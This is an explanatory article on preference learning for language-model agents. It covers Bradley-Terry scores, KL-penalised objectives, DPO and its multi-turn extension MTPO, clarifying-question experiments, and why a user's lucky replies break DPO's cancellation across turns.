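# Multi-turn and exploratory preference learning for language-model agents: open problems

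## How does preference learning work, and what changes with several turns or with exploration?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements, made by people or another model, of which of two outputs is better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text and then to follow instructions by imitating example answers. It suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or clarity, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

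The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning means training by trial and error towards a higher numerical reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern method to 2017 experiments in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and OpenAI credited the method in its announcement. In the standard version for language models, a judge compares single responses to a single prompt. But assistants now hold long conversations, and agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a code interpreter) take many steps before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded.

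### From comparisons to scores

Preference learning uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the judge preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response proposes an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

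A label like this gives the direction of a preference and nothing about its strength. To get numbers out of many labels, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

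If one response scores 2 and the other 1, a judge picks the first about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because adding the same amount to both leaves the gap unchanged. Direct preference optimization depends on this last property.

Older theories of choice offer a justification for the logistic curve. Zeng and colleagues explain it by supposing that a judge perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the formula above follows exactly. On this view, the 27% of verdicts that go against the higher score result from these random errors.

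A single score cannot always reproduce people's preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points to cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. People also differ from one another, and pairwise labels alone are not enough to determine which kinds of judge produced them.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates the hidden score. Developers usually start from a language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises

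$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. If the reward model gives the preferred response 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is 1.31. The finished reward model can score responses that no person has ever read, which is why a limited number of comparisons can drive a long training run. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, the reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

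### A charge for moving away from the starting model

The language model being trained is called a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible response $y$ in each situation $x$. The reward model is an estimate, and it is reliable only for responses similar to those in its training data. If the policy is trained only to maximize the reward model's score, then with enough optimization it drifts to text that scores well but reads badly, or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers.

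The usual remedy is to charge for distance from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

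This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by a normalising sum $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

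Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one scores one point higher. The rarer response's probability rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 99.96% with $\beta = 0.1$.

### Direct preference optimization

The classic method approaches this optimum in two stages: it fits a reward model, then runs reinforcement learning against it, with the policy generating responses throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a one-stage method that trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

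The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. A model such as Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{500}$ strings of just 100 tokens. But taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward second term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the term appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

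$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This cancellation makes DPO simple. The quantity $\ell(y)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the best policy than under the reference policy, and it can be calculated using only probabilities that a language model can compute for a given text. Training puts the current policy in place of $\pi^*$ and minimises the negative logarithm of the expression over the dataset. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order.

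Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, on summarizing Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small now, and Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has continued to do better in practice, despite being more complex. This is consistent with the derivation of DPO, which shows that the two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but not how close either gets to it with a finite set of comparisons.

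The two routes usually differ in where their data comes from. DPO in its original form learns from offline data, a fixed collection of pairs gathered before training starts, often from another model. Reinforcement learning typically uses on-policy data, meaning responses (or whole conversations) that the current model produces during training. This difference depends more on how developers collect the data than on the loss, since they can also run DPO in rounds on new pairs from the latest model.

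### A conversation as a decision process

The formulas so far don't include replies to the model's output. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adds them by describing a tool-using task as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for choices made in sequence. In the paper, a model solves mathematics problems by writing code, reading the output and continuing.

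A turn is one message or action by the model, followed by a reply from a user, a tool or an environment; the final turn may end the run without one. At turn $h$ the state $s_h$ is the conversation so far, which includes the original prompt, everything the model has written and every reply it has received. The policy picks an action $a_h$ with probability $\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$. The other side then returns a reply $o_h$ with probability $P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)$. This second rule is the transition, and it belongs to the user or the tool. The new state is the old one with $a_h$ and $o_h$ added. After $H$ turns there is a complete run,

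$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_H).$$

Treating the conversation as the state is a working simplification. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's situation as only partly observed. A file the model has not opened and a goal the user has not mentioned both affect what happens next.

Preferences carry over by comparing runs where the earlier formulas compared responses. A conversation-level preference is a judgement between two complete runs from the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model now applies to a hidden score $u(\tau)$ for the whole run. The objective becomes

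$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[u(\tau) - \beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\right],$$

with a charge at every turn. Set $H = 1$ and the single-response problem comes back. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, the sum has one term, and no transition occurs because nobody replies. Researchers call this one-step version a bandit problem, after the slot machine.

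A long response can still be a one-step problem. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats each token of a single response as an action for models that reason at length before answering. The next state is then just the old text plus the token the model chose, so the policy controls everything that happens. Training on conversations can also be a one-step problem. Rafailov and colleagues trained on 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic, each ending with two alternative final responses and a preference label. The training problem therefore has only one decision, made after a history that the model can no longer influence. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes benchmarks with fixed transcripts from interactive tasks, in which the model's response changes what it receives next.

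### What several turns and exploration change

When $H$ is greater than one, a tool or a person responds between the model's turns, so the policy controls only part of the run. The loss therefore has to exclude the words the model did not write, which Xiong and colleagues do by masking the tool's output. Their tool simplifies the problem because the same code in the same situation returns the same result. But a person asked the same question twice may give two different answers, and then the normalising terms of the later turns no longer cancel as $Z(x)$ did.

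The effect of a turn may also show only later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. People usually want a direct answer, and a question back to the user can look like evasion. Whether asking was the better choice depends on how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. The same difficulty arises when a seller opens with a high price. Judging the conversation at its end is more reliable, but it gives one judgment for all the turns, and the model's developers must work out which turns, and which words within them, led to it.

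The third difference is that the model may almost never produce the best response. This can happen even with one turn, but more turns make it worse. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes this point about KL-regularised training in general, which reweights responses the starting model can already produce. Very rare responses have nearly the same problem. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, but a response with a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy still ends up with only about one in 45,000.

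That calculation also assumes that the scores are known. But a judge can compare only responses that have been generated, and 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million response. Exploration means gathering feedback on responses, including ones the current policy seldom gives, because that feedback would be informative. The amount of exploration a task needs depends heavily on coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy already gives to the responses of a near-optimal policy.

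### Preferences and checkable rewards

Most agent training in 2025 and 2026 gets its main signal from a program that checks the result, rather than from preferences. The program might run unit tests on code or compare a final answer with the known one. Lambert's group named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024, in its work on the open model Tülu 3, and DeepSeek R1 made it popular soon afterwards. Agent training extends RLVR over many turns. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment returns a score between 0 and 1 after the last turn, based on how fully the agent completed the task. *SAPO* (2026) also describes feedback that is often sparse and arrives when the episode ends.

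In the notation above, RLVR differs only slightly from RLHF. A program computes the score $u(\tau)$, so it doesn't have to be inferred from comparisons. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) accordingly describes RLVR as a variant of RLHF. The two can also share data, as when Xiong and colleagues use a check of the final answer as the hidden score behind their preferences. An agent that trains on test results still has to deal with replies it does not control, delayed effects and good solutions it rarely finds, so methods developed for those problems in one setting can be used in the other.

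Lambert notes that many teams training reasoning models removed the KL penalty because their runs had grown longer, a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and they wanted the model to explore further. The case for removing it is weaker when the score is still an estimate of what people like.

Developers still rely on preferences for qualities that no unit test can check, such as whether an explanation made sense to the person who asked for it. DeepSeek R1's training, for example, ended with reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models trained on general preferences.

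## Why is it not enough to judge each turn on its own?

Whether a model should ask a clarifying question or answer at once depends on how well it would use the reply. Suppose a user asks when the football season starts, and is equally likely to mean American football or soccer. A model that picks one sport and answers at once succeeds half the time. In this example, a model that first asks which sport the user means succeeds 90% of the time if it uses the reply well, but only 40% of the time if it uses the reply badly, such as by losing track of the original question.

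A rater who sees only the first turn may well prefer the direct answer, especially a soccer fan who sees a soccer answer. Even a rater who tries to think ahead cannot settle the matter from the text alone, because the answer depends on the model. Let $q$ be the chance that the model uses the reply well, and count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The Q-value of a response is the expected final score if the model gives it now and then continues with its current policy:

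$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.9q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.5q, \qquad Q(\text{answer}) = 0.5.$$

Asking is better whenever $q$ is above 20%. If we count the user's extra effort as equivalent to a ten-point drop in success, the threshold rises to 40%. So the same question can be a mistake for one model and the right choice for another. A question that is a mistake early in training can also become the right choice as the model gets better at using replies, which makes the early label wrong.

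A conversation-level label avoids this because the judge sees how both runs ended. Suppose the judge prefers a success to a failure and flips a coin when the outcomes match. The run that began with a question then wins with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_{\text{ask}} - p_{\text{answer}}),$$

where each $p$ is a success rate. That gives 70% for a model that always uses the reply well and 45% for one that never does. The labels lean the right way in both cases, but they are noisy: even for the good model, three in ten favour answering at once. They also leave open which turn deserves the credit, a problem with methods of its own.

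### What turn-level labels do to clarifying questions

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, found this bias in UltraFeedback, a popular synthetic preference dataset. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the dataset with DPO and placed it in real emotional-support conversations to test whether it would clarify, follow up or acknowledge where the human supporter had. Its agreement with the humans fell for all three kinds of message as DPO training went on. There was no such trend during the earlier stage of training on example answers.

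Telling a model to ask more questions does not fix this, because the hard part is knowing when a question will help. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask more follow-up questions, these rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human supporters' 28%, but agreement on where to ask them remained poor.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested whether a model could learn to ask clarifying questions from later outcomes. They had a model propose six clarifying questions for each ambiguous query. Simulated users, each with a different intended answer, replied to every question, and a second model then gave a final answer. The researchers labelled as best the question that led to the intended answer for the most users. For comparison, they labelled the same candidates with an off-the-shelf reward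 model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They used the same DPO loss to train on each set of labels.

On three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the outcome-based labels gave F1 scores (a measure of how well the system's answers match the expected ones) of 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9. The single-turn labels gave 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5, and on one model they left the system slightly worse than before preference training. However, the outcome-based labels also had the advantage of using known answers to the same kind of question as in the test, while the reward model was trained on general chat. The benefit of looking ahead also depended on the method, since a second outcome-based scheme, which scored each question by how probable it made the right answers, did worse than the single-turn labels on one model.

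Zhang and colleagues also merged the questioning model and the answering model into one, and F1 fell by two to four points on all three base models. A drop is what we would expect from the football example, but the merger may have made the questions worse as well as the answers, so the result does not isolate the dependence on $q$.

### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

Looking one reply ahead is not enough for a conversation of ten turns. Lang and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which learns from comparisons of finished conversations of any fixed length. The model holds two conversations from the same prompt, and the judge compares their final states $s_{H+1}$ and $s'_{H+1}$, each containing a full transcript. MTPO needs only a function $\mathcal P(s_{H+1} \succ s'_{H+1})$, the chance that the judge prefers the first transcript, and does not assume the Bradley-Terry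 model or any hidden score.

Averaging over the conversations that two policies produce gives $\mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the chance that a conversation by $\pi$ beats one by $\pi'$. The objective is a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous rival:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Any policy wins half its comparisons against itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every opponent. The solution guarantees 50%, which makes it a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player in the game gains by changing strategy. It exists even when preferences form a cycle, such as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each option loses to one of the others, but a policy that produces each a third of the time doesn't lose to any of them on average.

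To keep the policy near the reference policy, the method charges both players for their distance from it:

$$\mathcal P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The divergence here is between distributions over whole conversations. Given the same conversation so far, each user reply has the same probability under either policy, so these probabilities cancel in the ratio and the divergence becomes a sum of penalties at each turn. With this penalty, the equilibrium is also unique.

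The judge's verdict covers a whole conversation, but a policy chooses one turn at a time. MTPO connects the two with a Q-function built from preferences:

$$Q_\beta^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\mathcal P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \beta\sum_{k=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_k)\big)\;\Big|\; s_h,a_h\Big].$$

The model gives response $a_h$ in situation $s_h$, then follows policy $\pi$ until the conversation ends. The term $\mathcal P(s_{H+1} \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the resulting conversation is preferred to one produced by the comparison policy $\pi'$.

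The policy $\pi'$ starts its conversation from the original prompt rather than from $s_h$, so that the comparison reflects mistakes made earlier in the conversation. Suppose the model has opened with a muddled question, after which its best continuation succeeds 45% of the time and its second-best 35%. Under the coin-flipping judge above, the best continuation beats the second-best in 55% of comparisons, which doesn't reflect the damage done by the opening question. Against a fresh conversation by a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the best continuation wins only 27.5%. Every continuation therefore scores poorly, and that low value passes back to the muddled question. Lang and colleagues prove that if each turn is optimized against this Q-function, the local gains add up to a gain in the whole-conversation objective.

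In each round $t$ the current policy plays against itself, and then updates at every state:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a_h\mid s_h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)^{\beta\eta_t}\;\pi_t(a_h\mid s_h)^{1-\beta\eta_t}\;e^{\eta_t Q_\beta^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s_h,a_h)}.$$

The first two factors blend the reference policy with the current one, and the third raises the probability of responses that lead to winning conversations. The step size is $\eta_t$.

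Suppose the reference policy in the football example asks 10% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the model uses replies well, the Q-value of asking is 0.2 higher than that of answering, which is half the gap in success rates. Starting from the reference policy with $\eta_1 = 2/(3\beta)$, one update raises the chance of asking from 10% to 30%, and with further updates it settles at 45%. If the model uses replies badly, the first update lowers the chance of asking to 7%.

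The main theorem states how fast the policy approaches the equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$ of the penalized game. With step sizes $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta^*\,\|\,\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{32\,H B^2}{\beta^2(t+1)}, \qquad B \le \max\Big\{4\beta H\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}},\,1\Big\},$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the Q-values and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any response. The proof follows the distance to the equilibrium from one round to the next. Each update shrinks it by a factor of $1-\beta\eta_t$ and adds an error proportional to $\eta_t^2$. One further term compares how $\pi_t$ and $\pi^*_\beta$ fare against $\pi_t$. It can only help, since $\pi_t$ scores exactly one half against itself and the equilibrium scores at least that. The guarantee holds for the latest policy, which is useful because many results about games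 cover only an average over all rounds, and averaging neural networks is awkward.

The theorem assumes a finite table of states and responses, exact Q-values and an update at every state, none of which holds for a conversational model. The bound also shrinks slowly. With ten turns, $\beta = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, it drops below 1 only after about 3.2 million updates, while Lang and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps. Their working version uses neural networks to represent the policy and estimate its value, relies on a preference model trained beforehand, and drops the term that ties each policy to the previous one. The theorem is a reason to think that the objective makes sense and that the update moves towards it, but experiments are needed to show whether the method works on language models.

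### The Education Dialogue experiment

Lang and colleagues built a test in which a teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution, to a student. Each student has a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities or class discussion, but the teacher does not know it at the start. The team used example conversations written by Google's Gemini Ultra to train two small models from Google's older T5 family to play teacher and student. They then trained the teacher further on preferences from Gemini Ultra, which chose the better of two conversations by criteria such as clear explanation and encouragement of questions.

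The experiment included two kinds of turn-level label. For the first, Gemini saw two possible replies by the teacher and predicted which would lead to a better conversation. For the second, which gave turn-level labelling the best chance of working, the team continued the conversation from each reply to the end, and Gemini compared the finished conversations. This comparison estimates the replies' long-run value under the policy that produced the continuations.

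The main comparison used T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each pairing. Single-turn RLHF refers to the version with predicted labels. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to whole conversations and trains the policy against it. The MTPO entries are for a variant in which a mixture of the current and reference policies plays the games.

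| Winner and opponent | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO variant against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO variant against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The table gives a range because the two published figures for that pairing do not add up to 100%. The top row is the fairest test of conversation-level labels, since both methods fit a reward model and train against it. The gain is slight for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. MTPO also replaces a fixed reward with comparisons against its own current policy, so its larger margins do not measure the effect of the labels alone.

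Flan-T5 XL, a smaller judge with 3 billion parameters, compared all the methods, including those trained on long-run value labels. Multi-turn RLHF beat both single-turn RLHF versions in about 60% of comparisons, and the MTPO variant won 63% to 65%. The value labels had no visible benefit, since RLHF trained on them won 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF trained on Gemini's predictions.

A language model played the student, and language models supplied the training labels and picked the winners, with no human judges. Lang and colleagues are open about this and describe the goal as matching Gemini's preferences. The win rates are therefore good evidence that the methods can learn one judge's preferences over whole conversations, but weak evidence that they improve teaching.

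They offer three conjectures about why turn-level labels did worse. The first is that the labels are inaccurate because it is hard to predict how a single reply affects a whole conversation. The second is that even accurate values go out of date as the policy changes. The third is that turn-level labels compare only replies that share the same history, not conversations that differ from the start.

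No experiment isolated any of the three explanations. The value labels come closest to testing the first, because they replace prediction with actual continuations. If poor foresight were the main problem, they should have closed much of the gap, but they did not. The other two explanations therefore look more likely, although noise in the continuations could also explain the result. Refreshing the value labels during training would test whether they go stale. Restarting the comparison policy from the current turn, with the rest of MTPO unchanged, would test whether the wider comparison matters.

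### Is a preference too weak a signal?

A judge who picks one of two conversations gives at most one bit of information, while a numerical reward can carry much more. If this difference were the main obstacle, better handling of turns would achieve little. Lang and colleagues tested whether it was, using Car Dealer, a task from an earlier benchmark. In this task, a model sells a car for as much as it can. The sale price is the true reward, so they could train on either the price itself or preferences generated from it by the Bradley-Terry model.

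Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO with online preferences reached 57.1. The 95% intervals, at most 0.3 either way, do not overlap, so the loss is real but only about 2%. When the methods learned from a stored set of preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Strangely, MTPO did better with a learned preference model than with direct access to the true one, which suggests that differences of about a point may come from details of training. Still, using preferences does not seem to lower the reward much in these results.

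Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reach a similar conclusion by proof. Their first result is a method that converts comparisons into rewards, so that an existing reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. The method keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new run, the method checks whether these functions give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, it has people compare the new run with one fixed run many times and converts the win rate into a score, for instance by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula. The algorithm needs no more runs than it would with true rewards, and the number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long training lasts.

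This requires a judge whose response to differences in score is known and sufficiently gradual. Wang and colleagues show what goes wrong with a judge who is never unsure. Suppose outcome 1 always beats outcome 2, which always beats outcome 3. One action is a gamble that leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal chance, and the other is a safe action that always leads to outcome 2. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes fit every verdict and make the gamble worse than the safe action (−0.25 against 0). Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 also fit every verdict but make the gamble better (0.25 against 0). No number of comparisons between outcomes can distinguish these two sets of rewards. Disagreements among judges look like noise, but they reveal how large a difference is.

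The same requirement can mean that long conversations need many more human comparisons. If the possible gap in score grows with the number of turns, it can reach the part of the logistic curve that is almost flat. The bound on comparisons grows with the inverse square of the curve's slope at the largest possible gap. This factor is about 26 when that gap is one point and nearly 500 million when it is ten. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis would remove this exponential growth. The problem is also smaller if the score for a whole conversation stays within a fixed range, however long the conversation lasts.

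Their second result does not assume hidden scores and covers judges who look only at final states, as in MTPO. Two copies of a learning algorithm play each other, and after each pair of runs the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. If the algorithm can handle rewards that change from round to round, the two copies find approximately the policy that no rival beats. With a finite table of states, the number of runs needed grows with the square of the number of states, which is impractical if every possible transcript is a state. The theory therefore shows that preferences are not a fundamentally harder signal to learn from than rewards, but long conversations remain difficult with either.

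### Evidence since 2024

The Education Dialogue and Car Dealer models are tiny by current standards, and no one appears to have published a direct replication on a large recent model with human judges. Later work has tested parts of the argument on newer models and with human labels.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored more than a dozen recent models on entire clarification dialogues. A simulated user has a hidden intention, and the model scores 1 for identifying it, minus penalties for length and for unhelpful questions. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both identified the right intention about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 scored 0.66 and Scout 0.44, largely because Scout took nearly twice as many turns. The benchmark also has a reference strategy that plans its questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to it, but still lost on average 56% of the strategy's advantage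 over answering immediately.

The same tests show how much a question's value depends on who answers it. When the user sometimes contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash's score fell from 0.57 to 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick still succeeded almost as often, but needed 2.5 turns instead of 1.6. Ta and colleagues measured existing models and did not train any on these scores, so their results show that the skill is still weak, but not which labels would teach it best.

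The strongest evidence for turn-level labels comes from human judgments. For *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected about 32,000 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images, covering both single turns and whole conversations. Models trained to predict these preferences did better when they learned from the turn-level judgments. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations.

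This result does not justify turn-level labels as a goal, because Chen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human verdicts, not how well an assistant behaves after training on them. A label can be easy to predict even when it marks the premature answer about football as the better one. But the result does expose the weak point of conversation-level training, which depends on a judge who can assess a whole conversation. AI judges, which supplied every preference in Education Dialogue, were least reliable at that task.

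Turn-level training remains in use, partly because it is simple. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes training a voice assistant by generating several candidate replies to each user turn, scoring them automatically for qualities such as meaning and sound, and applying DPO to the resulting pairs. Each pair is a one-step problem, so the standard DPO derivation holds unchanged.

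## Why does direct preference optimization fail when someone else speaks between turns?

DPO is harder to apply to whole conversations than to single turns. It expresses a difference in score as a difference in the model's log-probabilities, but a conversation can also score well because the user happened to reply helpfully. Xiong and colleagues derived the size of this effect for the penalized objective over $H$ turns.

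### Working backwards from the last turn

The derivation starts at the last turn because nobody replies after it. With the conversation so far fixed, choosing $a_H$ is the single-response problem and has the same solution. The highest achievable expected score, after subtracting the KL penalty, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the normalising sum, which is the value $V_H(s_H)$ of the situation.

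One turn earlier, a response is worth the average value of the situations it may lead to. Repeating the step back to the first turn gives a Q-value for every response and a value for every situation:

$$Q_h(s_h,a_h) = \begin{cases} u(\tau) & h = H,\\ \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big] & h < H,\end{cases} \qquad V_h(s_h) = \beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_h)\,e^{Q_h(s_h,a)/\beta}.$$

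These Q-values assume that the model follows the best policy from then on, not its current one, and they include the penalties of later turns. The best policy at each turn is

$$\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)\,e^{(Q_h(s_h,a_h)-V_h(s_h))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$Q_h(s_h,a_h) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)} + V_h(s_h).$$

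With one turn, the only leftover value is $V_1(x)$, which is the same for both responses and cancels. With several turns there is one leftover value per turn, and the later ones depend on what the user said. Adding the equations for all the turns leaves

$$u(\tau) = \beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)} + V_1(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big]\Big)}_{L(\tau)}.$$

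The first sum involves only the model's own words, and DPO can compute it. The constant $V_1(x)$ still cancels between two conversations from the same prompt. The last sum, $L(\tau)$, measures luck: at each turn, it compares the value after the reply that came with the average over the replies that might have come. So the difference in score between two conversations is

$$u(\tau_w) - u(\tau_l) = \beta\big[\ell(\tau_w) - \ell(\tau_l)\big] + L(\tau_w) - L(\tau_l),$$

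where $\ell(\tau)$ is the sum of the log-ratios over a conversation. A loss that uses only the first bracket has to fit the luck with the model's words.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the luck term. With probability at least 0.9,

$$|L(\tau)| \le 4\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sigma_h^2\Big]^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance in value that comes from the reply at turn $h$. Each reply's luck averages zero whatever came before, so the variances add, and a random quantity rarely lands more than four standard deviations from its average. Typical luck therefore grows with the square root of the number of replies. Nine replies that each move the value by a standard deviation of 0.2 give a total with a standard deviation of 0.6. That may look harmless next to a score between 0 and 1, but the loss divides it by $\beta$.

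### A lucky reply in numbers

Suppose a model opens two conversations with the same message. One user replies helpfully and the other curtly, and the two replies were equally likely. The conversation is worth 1 after the helpful reply and 0 after the curt one, whatever the model writes next. The average is 0.5, so the luck terms are +0.5 and −0.5. Since the model's closing messages can't change either result, the best policy for them is the reference policy.

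Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers the lucky conversation 73% of the time. A loss without the luck term can match that figure only if $\beta[\ell(\tau_w)-\ell(\tau_l)] = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability gap must be 10, which is a probability ratio of about 22,000. The opening message is the same in both conversations and cancels, so the whole gap must come from the closing messages.

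Suppose each closing message has a probability of 30% under the reference policy. Training can raise the probability of the message that followed the helpful reply to at most 100%, which supplies only 1.2 of the gap of 10. The other 8.8 has to come from lowering the probability of the message to the curt user from 30% to about 0.005%, even though that message may have been the best possible answer to a curt user. The lost probability goes to other answers, including some that no judge has ever seen. If the judge always picks the better outcome, no finite gap fits the labels, so training keeps widening it.

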